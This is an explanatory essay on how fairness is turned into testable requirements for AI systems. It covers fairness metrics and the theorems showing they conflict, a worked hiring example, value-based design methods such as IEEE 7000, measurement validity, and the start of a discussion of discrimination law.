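# How fairness and other values are turned into engineering requirements for AI systems

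## Fairness metrics, requirements and why the metrics conflict

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research on whether automated decisions treat people and groups justly. The computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers who work in it mostly study software that sorts people. For example, a program scores a job application, a loan request or a defendant's risk of reoffending, and somebody acts on the score. Laws and company principles demand that such software be fair, and so do people in opinion polls. To build it, an engineer needs something more specific, a quantity to measure and a limit to meet, but researchers have proposed more fairness metrics than any one system can satisfy at once.

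### From a value to a threshold

Suppose a tool reads job applications and either passes each one to a recruiter or rejects it. Fairness is the value here, meaning something people hold to be good, stated without a way to measure it. A norm is a rule about what respecting that value requires in a particular setting, such as "an applicant who can do the job should have the same chance of an interview whatever her sex". Sex is a protected attribute, which means the law restricts unequal treatment based on it. A metric is a number that measures how closely the tool follows the norm. It could be the gap between the share of qualified women whom the tool passes on and the share of qualified men. The threshold is the limit beyond which the tool fails, say five percentage points. Together, these give a requirement, a statement specific enough to test: "on the test applications, the shares of qualified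 women and qualified men whom the tool passes on may differ by at most five percentage points".

Someone made a choice at each of those steps, and the choice of norm matters most. A different employer might start from the norm that women should receive interviews in proportion to their applications. Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in AI*, call this equal outcome and contrast it with equal treatment, where everyone faces the same objective criteria. Many people would consider either one fair, but they lead to different metrics, and a tool can pass one while failing the other badly.

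Any metric also differs from the value it is meant to measure. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide from the makers of Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, classes fairness as an "unobservable theoretical construct", like socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness. Researchers can't measure such things directly, so they choose something they can count and argue that it tracks what they care about. That argument can be wrong, so a tool may meet its fairness requirement and still be unfair.

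### The definitions

Most fairness metrics use two facts about each applicant: whether the tool selected her and whether she was actually qualified. In the formulas below, P(x | y) means "the share of y who are x", and A and B are two groups of applicants.

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision:

selection rate of A = P(selected | A) = number selected from A ÷ number of applicants in A

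The impact ratio compares a group with whichever group does best:

impact ratio of B = selection rate of B ÷ highest selection rate of any group

An impact ratio of 0.5 means that a group's members are selected at half the rate of the most successful group's. The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from 1978 under which a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact.

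Demographic parity holds when the selection rates are equal:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

In an example from Giannopoulos and colleagues, 20 men and 10 women apply, and if the tool selects 10 of the men, it must select 5 of the women. This condition is also called statistical parity or independence.

Equal opportunity looks only at the people who deserve the good outcome:

P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B)

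Suppose that 10 of the men and 6 of the women are good matches for the job. If the tool picks 5 of those men, it must pick 3 of those women, so that it picks half of the qualified people in each group. Statisticians call this share the true positive rate. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, or the share of qualified people the tool wrongly turns away.

Equalized odds adds a second condition to equal opportunity, for the unqualified:

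P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B)

This quantity is the false positive rate. When both conditions hold, the tool makes each type of mistake at the same rate in every group. A person's chance of selection then depends on whether she is qualified, and her group makes no further difference.

Predictive parity turns the question round and starts from the people the tool selected:

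P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B)

This metric compares positive predictive value across groups. A recruiter who receives a shortlist would care about it because, when the values are equal, a place on the list is equally good evidence about every candidate. The corresponding metric for tools that output a score instead of a yes or no is calibration within groups. For example, 70% of the people in A who score 0.7 should turn out to be qualified, and likewise in B.

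Individual fairness leaves groups out of it. The idea comes from Cynthia Dwork and co-authors, and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the formula as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where x and y are two people, M(x) and M(y) are the decisions they get, d measures how different the people are and D how different the decisions are. In words: similar people should get similar decisions. The trouble is d. Somebody has to specify how similar a self-taught programmer with six years' experience is to a graduate with two, and most of the moral disagreement about hiring is hiding inside that number.

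Two common variants are conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. Conditional statistical parity requires equal selection rates only among people who share some legitimate feature, such as the job they applied for. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* uses Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions to show why one might want this condition. Men had the higher admission rate overall, but women had applied more to the competitive departments. When the 85 departments were examined separately, only four showed a bias against women, and six showed a bias against men. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a person would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different. To check this, an analyst must first build a causal model of what else about the person would have changed.

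These definitions also differ in the data needed to compute them. Demographic parity requires only the decisions and the group labels, and conditional statistical parity also requires the legitimate feature. Equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all require "ground truth", a record of who was really qualified. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that a bank can often get this record, since borrowers either repay or don't. Ground truth is much less reliable in hiring, because the label usually comes from earlier human decisions, which may have been biased, and nobody observes how the rejected applicants would have performed. The discussion below assumes that the label "qualified" is correct, which favors every metric that relies on it.

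### A worked example

Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified in A and 20 in B. In both groups, the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

It therefore selects 45 people from A (40 qualified and 5 unqualified) and 24 from B (16 qualified and 8 unqualified). Equalized odds holds by construction. The impact ratio is 24 ÷ 45 = 0.53, far below four-fifths. Predictive parity also fails, because 89% of the people selected from A are qualified (40 of 45), compared with 67% of those selected from B (16 of 24).

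Now suppose that the employer wants an impact ratio of 0.8 and leaves group A alone. The tool must select 36 people from B, but B has only 20 qualified applicants. In the best case, the tool selects all 20, and the other 16 places go to unqualified people. B's true positive rate rises to 100%, against 80% in A, and its false positive rate rises to 16 out of 80, or 20%, against 10% in A, so the tool no longer satisfies equalized odds. If the tool still selects only 16 of B's qualified applicants, the other 20 places go to unqualified people and the false positive rate is 25%.

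If the recruiter insists on predictive parity and keeps B's true positive rate at 80%, the tool still selects 16 qualified people from B. It can then select only 2 unqualified ones, because 89% of B's selections must be qualified. B gets 18 places, and the impact ratio drops to 0.40, which is lower than it was at the start.

| | Group A | Group B, original tool | Group B, raised to 36 (best case) | Group B, with predictive parity |
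|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 45 | 24 | 36 | 18 |
| Qualified people selected | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified people selected | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 | 16 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 20% | 2.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 67% | 56% | 89% |
| Impact ratio | 1 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The employer could also reach 0.8 by cutting A's selections from 45 to 30 and leaving B's at 24, so that nobody in B gains. Even if all 30 are qualified, only 60% of A's qualified applicants are selected, compared with 80% of B's.

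The 0.8 target can still be reasonable. Fairlearn's guide lists two situations in which demographic parity makes sense. The data may be wrong, for example because past managers underrated people from B and the true number of qualified applicants is higher than 20. Or the data may be accurate but reflect an injustice, for example because people from B never had access to the training. If neither is true, the metric may not measure anything useful. The guide also quotes a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan on a known weakness of the metric. A company can hire from both groups at the same rate but choose carefully in only one of them. This satisfies demographic parity, but the carelessly hired group then performs worse, and the company has created a bad track record for it.

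### Why the numbers cannot all match

Two short equations show that the same conflict arises for any tool and any pair of groups with different base rates. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members who are qualified (0.5 in A, 0.2 in B).

The first one splits the selection rate into its parts:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For B this gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, as before. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

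selection rate of A − selection rate of B = (p of A − p of B) × (TPR − FPR)

which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the example. Demographic parity needs the left side to be zero. So, as Bargh and colleagues prove, it can hold together with equalized odds only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR, and a tool with TPR equal to FPR is selecting at random. Their own illustration is a bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of its established applicants repay on time but only a tenth of its young ones. The bank can satisfy both criteria by passing 30% of the good risks and 30% of the bad risks in each group. It could get the same result by drawing lots.

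The second equation comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and brings in the positive predictive value, PPV:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

FNR is the false negative rate. The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it holds however the tool is designed. If PPV and FNR are equal across the groups, FPR must be higher in the group with the higher p. In the last column of the table, both groups have a PPV of 89% and a true positive rate of 80% (an FNR of 20%), so the false positive rate must be 10% in A and 2.5% in B.

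Chouldechova derived the equation to settle a dispute over COMPAS, a product that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. A "positive" here counts against the defendant. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk label indicated about the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova checked 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' numbers were right. In those data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With these base rates and equal PPV and FNR, the equation gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Moving the cutoff for "high risk" did not eliminate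 the gap.

Working at the same time, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the counterpart for scores. They wanted three things at once: calibration within groups, the same average score for the qualified members of both groups, and the same average score for the unqualified members of both groups. (The last two are equalized odds, restated for scores.) The reason this fails is short enough to give here. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate. Write x for the average score of the qualified and y for that of the unqualified, and

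p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, or equivalently p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y

If x and y are the same in two groups but p differs, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0. Every qualified person then scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0, so the tool makes no errors.

Calibration also rules out equal average scores across whole groups, since each average is just the base rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits a 2023 book by Barocas and co-authors with the general statement: when base rates differ, any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible. (Tools that select at random or never err are the exceptions, depending on the pair.)

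### When the impossibility does not apply

Kleinberg and colleagues show that their three conditions can hold together only when base rates are equal across groups or prediction is perfect. With equal base rates, the proof guarantees only that some scoring meets the conditions, not that every tool does. The scoring it gives as an example assigns everyone the same number, which wouldn't help a recruiter choose between candidates. Chouldechova's equation allows the same two exceptions.

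Real requirements don't demand exact equality, but allowing some tolerance does not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that satisfying all three conditions even approximately requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. How much tolerance is enough is a practical question, and Bell and co-workers reported in 2023 that permitting small violations often made several criteria achievable together, especially with accurate models.

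Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why accuracy helps. They show that the unfairness of a yes-or-no prediction has a fixed total, which they call a budget:

imbalance in error rates + imbalance in predictive values = mean squared error × gap in group shares

The imbalances are weighted sums, and the "gap in group shares" is A's share of all qualified people minus A's share of all unqualified people. In the hiring example, A supplies 50 of the 70 qualified applicants and 50 of the 130 unqualified ones, a gap of 0.33. The mean squared error, which measures how far the tool's verdicts are from the truth, is 0.115. Multiplying the two gives the total imbalance, or budget, of 0.038. Because the error rates match, all of this imbalance is in the predictive values. Raising B to 36 selections makes the tool slightly less accurate, which increases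 the total to 0.041. The predictive values now contribute 0.060, and the error rates, which now favour B, contribute −0.019.

When Elzayn and Goldin ran standard fairness-correction methods on the COMPAS data, they again found that methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and to increase total unfairness as well. A better predictor reduces the total. This counts against the common view that making a system fairer always makes it less accurate, but the total is a net sum in which opposite injustices cancel, and Elzayn and Goldin say that this cancelling has no moral standing.

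The theorems also assume that the outcome has only two values. For a tool that predicts a quantity, such as next year's sales, Elzayn and Goldin construct a case where calibration and balance both hold even though the groups are unequal and the predictions are imperfect. The case is rather special, because the one feature that the tool sees must account for the whole connection between group and outcome. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) offers another way out by modelling people who change their behaviour in response to what is at stake in a decision. It finds that a designer who can adjust those stakes can reconcile equal error rates with predictive parity, but an employer screening this month's applicants cannot adjust them.

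Setting a separate cutoff for each group does not resolve the conflict between metrics. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Under any common cutoff, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives. Separate cutoffs can equalise the error rates, but by Chouldechova's equation, the probability that a positive result is correct then differs between the groups.

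The p in these equations is the recorded base rate. If past managers misjudged people from B, the 20% reflects their judgments, not the share of B who were qualified. The equations still hold for anyone who uses those labels, but they no longer describe a conflict between ways of being fair to qualified people.

### Difference or ratio

Even when everyone agrees on demographic parity, a system can pass or fail depending on whether engineers measure the difference between selection rates or their ratio. The Fairlearn toolkit offers both. The difference is the highest selection rate minus the lowest, where 0 is perfect, and the ratio is the lowest divided by the highest, where 1 is perfect. Common thresholds are a difference below 0.1 and a ratio of at least 0.8. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the 0.1 threshold as a research convention with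 no legal force.

The difference and ratio tests give the same result for the hiring tool. The original version fails both (0.21 and 0.53), and the version with 36 selections from B passes both (0.09 and 0.80). But the tests can disagree. If a popular employer selects 4% of one group and 2% of the other, the difference of 0.02 passes easily, while the ratio of 0.5 clearly fails. If an employer selects 90% and 75%, the difference of 0.15 fails and the ratio of 0.83 passes. The ratio also depends on whether it is calculated from selections or rejections. The popular employer rejects 96% and 98%, which gives a ratio of 0.98 for the same decisions.

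Neither the difference nor the ratio is the correct form. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a test of how often AI models wrongly match two faces, notes that a difference depends on the overall level of the rates, so a system with many errors can show a large gap even when the groups' rates are close in relative terms. A ratio can be compared across levels, but it becomes unstable as the lowest rate approaches zero. For scarce goods like jobs, the ratio seems closer to what a rejected applicant would complain about, which is that members of the other group had twice her chance.

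Legal standards that use a number have used the ratio. Guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) compare each group's rate with the highest group's rate. The EEOC has since voted to rescind them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Under the guidelines, gaps too small to fail the cutoff could still count as adverse impact if they were statistically and practically significant, and larger gaps might not count if they rested on small numbers.

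Software that only checks for 0.8 leaves out those qualifications. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested AI agents, meaning language models set up to make decisions, on hiring and other tasks. The impact ratio fell below four-fifths in one of 34 comparisons, where a model selected 50.0% of candidates with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of black women, a ratio of 0.774. The test used 24 invented profiles. *AgentFairBench* treats the figure as a screening result, not a finding of discrimination, which seems right because the four-fifths rule doesn't account for sampling error. Ferrara argues more generally that a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones, and would replace it with statistical tests whose requirements depend on group size.

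In Fairlearn's demonstration data, which has 18 records in three groups, the demographic parity difference is 0.25, but the equalized odds difference is 1.0, the largest possible. The 1.0 comes from just three people. The model selected both unqualified members of one group and did not select the only unqualified member of another.

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, compared several fairness metrics on two face-recognition models and reports persistent conflict between them. As the cutoff for declaring a match rose, the accuracy gap between groups shrank from about 0.17 to 0.07, while the gap in false negative rates stayed low. An auditor could have called the same model biased or balanced, depending on the metric. The study is weak evidence for anything stronger because it groups people by the first letter of their names, so it can show how metrics behave but not how real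 groups fare. In the group results that Alsayed prints for one cutoff, the same group also does worst on accuracy, false positives and false negatives, although the size of the gap differs by metric.

### Who decides, and two questions to keep apart

Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". An engineer can work out from the equations which combinations of metrics her system can't satisfy, but someone has to choose which of the possible combinations it should satisfy. Three groups have a claim to make that choice. Lawmakers (legislators and regulators) write the rules that a system must obey. Practitioners, the people who design, build, test and manage AI systems, pick the metric and set the threshold, often before any rule requires it. The third group is the public, whose members apply for the jobs and the loans.

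How important these groups say fairness is and which definition of it they accept are separate questions, and a survey that asks only one leaves the other unanswered. A regulator, an engineer and an applicant from group B could all put fairness at the top of their list and still judge the hiring tool differently. The regulator might want it withdrawn because its impact ratio is 0.53, while the engineer might find it acceptable because the groups' error rates are identical. The applicant might think that two people with the same skills should get the same answer, and have no view about group averages. Two people could also both accept equalized odds as the meaning of fairness, while only one of them would give up a good deal of it for more privacy or a more accurate tool.

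## Deriving a requirement from the word fairness

Philosophers and engineers have devised several procedures for turning a word that everyone accepts, such as "fairness", into a testable requirement. Some involve much more documentation than others, but all divide the work into steps and require someone to give a reason for each step.

### The values hierarchy

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the simplest procedure, the values hierarchy, in 2013. It puts values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Before deriving norms from a value, designers have to settle what the value means. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) uses the example of privacy in a health app, where each meaning leads to different requirements. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the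 app needs a database of what each user has agreed to share, and a screen where users can change their choices. If privacy means that information stays where it belongs, so that a doctor sees medical data and an employer doesn't, the designers must first work out what people consider appropriate in each setting.

Designers can also work up the hierarchy by taking an existing requirement and asking what it is for. This is useful when someone finds a limit of 0.8 in old code and nobody remembers why it is there.

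The steps from a value down to a requirement are not deductions. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, break privacy down into informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased, then turn informed consent into a box that users must actively tick. They stress that these norms might be insufficient or irrelevant in another setting. Someone could value privacy and reject the right to erasure without making a logical mistake.

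The link between a requirement and the norm above it is looser than logical entailment. The requirement may be a means of satisfying the norm, contribute to satisfying it, make that possible or remove an obstacle to it. Each of these claims needs an argument, which usually rests on facts about the setting. The tick-box, for instance, serves informed consent only if people read the text beside it.

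Van de Poel also distinguishes between disagreements about whether a value is relevant to a design, how much it matters compared with other values, what it means, and what it requires in the particular case. The hierarchy mostly helps with the last two. For conflicts between values, he lists other strategies, such as setting a minimum that the design must meet for each value.

### IEEE 7000

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, turned similar ideas into a formal procedure in 2021. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain how it works in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*. Both helped write the standard, Spiekermann as vice-chair.

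A team begins by asking three questions, together with people the system would affect. What good and harm would the system do if everyone used it? How would it affect people's character in the long run? Which of the team's own principles does it touch? These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, respectively. Answering them for a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students listed 54 ways the platform could harm a value and 63 ways it could promote one.

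The team then sorts the collected values into core values and value qualities. A core value is central to the system, and a value quality is a concrete way the system could support or undermine that value. Informed consent, for example, is a quality of privacy. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the resulting clusters, each made up of a core value and its qualities.

Next, the team turns each pair of core value and value quality into an ethical value requirement. For privacy and informed consent, the requirement might be that users can consent easily after reading information that a layperson understands at once. Spiekermann and Winkler encourage teams to add thresholds that a tester can check. Finally, the team looks for threats, meaning anything that could stop the system from meeting the requirement, and writes a system requirement to counter each one. The team uses a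 document called the Value Register to number every link, so a reader can trace a feature back to the value behind it.

Some of the requirements have nothing to do with software. Spiekermann and Winkler describe a shop that wanted to track its older customers indoors. Students who had read a standard list of values named privacy as the main issue. Other students went to the shop and talked to the customers, who cared more about getting help quickly. That led to a big green button for calling staff and a requirement that the shop employ enough staff to answer.

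Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that teams should keep lists of approved values out of early discussions. Their concern about such lists is reasonable, but one student exercise is weak evidence for the conclusion. Teams would still consider privacy, because they check their ranking of values against the law and existing ethical guidelines.

### The EU expert group's seven requirements

In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI instead began its guidelines with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group drew seven requirements from these principles, as summarised in *Implementing AI Ethics* (Agbese, Khan and Mohanani, 2023). Autonomy leads to human agency and oversight, and explicability leads to transparency. Prevention of harm leads to technical robustness and safety, and to privacy and data governance. Fairness leads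 to accountability and to "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". The remaining requirement, societal and environmental well-being, draws on both fairness and prevention of harm.

The principle of fairness becomes part of a requirement that also has "fairness" in its name. The requirement covers unfair bias, accessibility, design for all users and stakeholder participation. An engineer can learn from it which topics to consider, but not whether a tool with an impact ratio of 0.53 passes. Nobody can test a system against these seven items as written, so they are closer to values and norms than to requirements.

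Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, try to get nearer to practice, but their fairness chapter moves from equal opportunity to equal outcomes without giving a reason. They define fairness as a commitment to equal opportunities and impartiality, then ask developers to analyse their systems for bias. Their example is a credit-scoring system that gives good scores to 85% of a majority and 50% of a minority, which they say might indicate a violation of statistical parity and hence of fairness. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, concerns equal outcomes. Whether the system denies anyone an equal opportunity depends on how many people in each group would repay, which the example doesn't include.

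### Two requirements for one hiring tool

The same method can produce two different fairness requirements for the hiring tool. Both chains in the table start from fairness, and each row below that makes the one above it more specific.

| Step | Chain ending in demographic parity | Chain ending in equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness | Fairness |
| What fairness means in hiring | Both groups get their share of the chances | People who can do the job get the same chance |
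| Norm | Each group should receive interviews in proportion to its applications | An applicant who can do the job should be as likely to get an interview whichever group she belongs to |
| Metric | Impact ratio | Gap between the groups' true positive rates |
| Requirement | On the test applications, the impact ratio is at least 0.8 | On the test applications, the gap is at most five percentage points |
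| The tool as built | Fails (0.53) | Passes (no gap) |

The chains diverge at the row where someone decides what fairness means in hiring, before anyone has mentioned a metric. The steps below it are fairly ordinary engineering.

Someone who understands the word "fairness" could reasonably choose either chain. They might choose the left-hand chain to make up for training that past employers denied to group B. Or they might choose the right-hand chain because the employer can't undo that history with a screening tool, but can make sure the tool adds no further disadvantage.

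A team following IEEE 7000 would next look for threats. In the left-hand chain, the main threat is that demographic parity permits careless selection from one group, so the team might require a report on how many of the selected people in each group are qualified. In the right-hand chain, the main threat is a wrong record of who was qualified, so the team might have two assessors independently re-examine a sample of rejected applications.

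With these numbers, the employer could avoid the choice by adopting both requirements. If group A's results stay as they are, the tool can advance 36 people from B, 17 qualified and 19 not. The impact ratio is then 0.80, and B's true positive rate is 85% against A's 80%. But the tool has turned away three qualified people from B while advancing 19 unqualified people from the same group. Those three have an obvious complaint that neither requirement covers.

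### Whether the metric measures fairness

Even if each step from a value to a metric is sensible, the metric may not measure that value. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow checks for this from psychology, education and political science. A metric is reliable if similar inputs give similar numbers each time, and valid if it measures the concept it is meant to measure.

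Their example of poor reliability is a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience. A model that inferred teaching quality from pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The right-hand requirement in the table has a similar weakness. Group B has only 20 qualified applicants, so a single decision moves its true positive rate by five percentage points, the whole tolerance. The tool could therefore fail the requirement next month even if nobody changes the tool.

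Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, and Fairlearn's guide now presents the same seven to its users. Three of them are particularly awkward for fairness metrics:

- Content validity is about whether the number covers everything that belongs to the concept. The metric called equal opportunity does poorly against its own name. Jacobs and Wallach cite Richard Arneson, who sets out four understandings of equal opportunity, and they think that metrics based on parity could express one or two of them at most. An applicant who never had access to training counts as unqualified, so the metric leaves her out. On a broader understanding, she is the person with the strongest complaint.
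- Convergent validity is about whether the number agrees with other accepted measures of the same concept. Demographic parity and equal opportunity disagree about the hiring tool.
- Consequential validity is about what happens once people act on the number. Schools that faced penalties for low scores began teaching to the test. Cutting group A's selections to reach 0.8 would be a similar response.

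The main argument of Jacobs and Wallach's paper is that fairness metrics usually disagree because they measure different things, not because one of them is faulty. In their view, the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were arguing about what fairness is, but they did so in statistical terms, which excluded many of the people with the most at stake.

An engineer can use these checks to reject a bad metric, but not to choose between the two columns of the table. Validity is also a matter of degree, so working through all seven aspects doesn't give a pass or fail result. Jacobs and Wallach accept both points and want people to argue about values openly, as values.

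The same gap exists for generative AI. In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) find that researchers have built many benchmarks but often do not define unfairness.

### One word in several disciplines

People from different fields may not notice that they have chosen different chains. *This Thing Called Fairness*, a 2019 paper by Deirdre Mulligan and co-authors, describes this problem. Lawyers tend to think of proper procedure and protection from discrimination. Social scientists look at power and institutions, people in quantitative fields look for a property they can compute, and philosophers ask what is morally right. All of them say "fairness", so a project team can believe it agrees until somebody writes the code. The paper uses risk scores in criminal justice as its case and offers a tool for working out which idea of fairness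 a speaker has in mind.

Fairness has different meanings even within technology law. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (Stiehle, Funke et al., 2026) derives design strategies from the EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on very large online platforms. In the Act, fairness concerns the balance of rights and obligations between a platform and the businesses that use it. One resulting strategy is to rank other companies' products on the same terms as the platform's own. It follows from the Act's meaning of fairness, but it has no bearing on whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

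### What the tool predicts

Both chains also assume that the tool predicts the right thing. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas spent six months observing a corporate data science team, and in 2019 described how such teams turn a vague business goal into something a model can predict. They found that the choice of what to predict was negotiable and that team members rarely made it with moral questions explicitly in mind. Yet that choice can determine much about how fair the tool is before anyone picks a metric. "Find good applicants" could become "predict whom our recruiters would have shortlisted", "predict who will get a high rating from a manager" or "predict who will stay two years". A group that does well on one of these may do badly on another.

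Jacobs and Wallach describe a US health care case that Obermeyer and co-workers had analysed. Some hospital programmes use software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Need is hard to observe, so developers had the software predict costs instead. But black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients selected by the model Obermeyer and co-workers examined were black. An engineer who checked how well the software predicted costs for each group might have found little wrong.

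A similar problem could go unnoticed in the hiring tool. Suppose that "qualified" means "rated highly by a manager", and that managers underrated 10 qualified people in group B, so the group has 30 qualified applicants but only 20 on record. The tool selects 16 of those 20 and probably one of the other 10, since it selects 10% of applicants recorded as unqualified. That makes 17 out of 30, or 57%, compared with 80% in group A. The real gap is 23 percentage points, but the tool still meets the requirement because it selects 80% of the applicants recorded as qualified in each group.

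### Evidence that the methods change products

All this takes time and money, and there is little evidence that it leads to better systems. The obvious experiment is to have separate teams build the same software, using different methods or none, and compare the results. Winkler (2023) writes in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* that nobody has done this.

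Winkler tried a less demanding method. He asked 293 people, mostly students, what the makers of a navigation app should never forget if their app were the only one on the market. Some answered in terms of goals or needs, others in terms of values (under one of two definitions) or ordinary user requirements. Winkler and an assistant broke the answers down into 89 system requirements. Another 162 people then rated these for their effects on individuals, society, the economy, the environment and the app's own long-term use.

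Asking for values made no real difference to the ratings. The only significant gap was in economic effects, where one of the values groups scored slightly lower than the user-requirements group (5.61 against 5.75 on a seven-point scale). The study did not test IEEE 7000, because participants spent about five minutes on the task and skipped the three moral questions. But it is evidence against the idea that just asking people about values leads them to write more ethical requirements. Winkler had worked on the standard and Spiekermann supervised his thesis, so he had no obvious motive for finding no effect.

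Case studies are more favorable. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, expected the method to change 80–85% of how one designs a system. They also write that teams using it detect ten times as many potential harms as in ordinary development. But the first figure is one manager's estimate, and the second includes harms that teams noticed whether or not they fixed them. In the telemedicine case, the start-up had already settled its business purpose, and its managers would accept only limited changes.

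Van de Poel, who helped found this field, sees few good examples of designers following such a method from start to finish and then evaluating it systematically. He also writes that there are no good methods for checking whether a finished design embodies the values its makers intended.

Even less research covers the step from values to requirements. Alidoosti, Lago and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring ethical values in software systems*, reviewed 85 studies of ethics in software engineering. Stiehle and colleagues reported in 2026 that the review found only two studies of that step. Patricia Lago co-wrote both papers, so the count is probably right.

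Recent work has produced more tools without filling this gap. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues express values as formal rules so that software can detect when two of them conflict. They demonstrate this on one case, a network of body-worn medical sensors. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applies the IEEE 7000 method to a career-counselling chatbot to identify the values at stake in its conversations and where the chatbot undermined them. Both papers show that people can use such methods, but neither shows that the resulting product is fairer.

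### The case for writing the steps down

Defenders of these methods can accept much of this criticism, because they don't claim that the steps prove anything. Aizenberg and van den Hoven argue that a written hierarchy lets everyone involved, including the people the system affects, debate each design choice and the reasons for it. An applicant from group B who sees the table above can point to the row she rejects. If the company told her only that its tool is fair, she would have no specific choice to dispute. Spiekermann and Winkler make a similar case for the Value Register, which lets an organisation look up later why it made a decision.

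This is a good reply, and it holds even if the methods never produce a better requirement. But it depends on who takes part and who can read the record. Van de Poel warns that negotiation over values can favour powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised ones. If the employer records only the chain it chose, the applicant won't learn that there was another.

IEEE 7000 is also voluntary, so no one has to keep such a record. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) argues that this may make the standard less effective than binding law such as the EU's AI Act. The ten Finnish software executives whom Agbese and colleagues interviewed would probably agree, since they implemented ethical requirements as legal ones, mainly those of data protection law.

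## What lawmakers mean by fairness

Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union rarely express fairness as a number. They mostly deal with it through discrimination law, where a judge has to decide why two groups fared differently and whether the employer had a good enough reason. A fairness metric gives only the size of the difference. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) warn that an engineer who asks what value her metric must have for her system to be legal will usually get some version of "it depends" as an answer.

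*On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019) describes two aims behind discrimination law. One is anti-classification, the idea that nobody should sort people by race or sex. The other is anti-subordination, the idea that the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that takes unequal treatment. An employer who refuses to hire women violates both. The aims conflict when an employer would have to consider race to help a group that its hiring has disadvantaged. Since April 2025, the US government has moved federal policy a long way towards anti-classification.

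### A disparate impact case in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A worker can bring two kinds of claim. The first is for disparate treatment, when an employer treats someone worse because of a protected attribute. An employer can do this through software. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 US legal actions over algorithms. In one, the EEOC alleged that the recruiting software of a company called iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled. A separate statute covers age discrimination.

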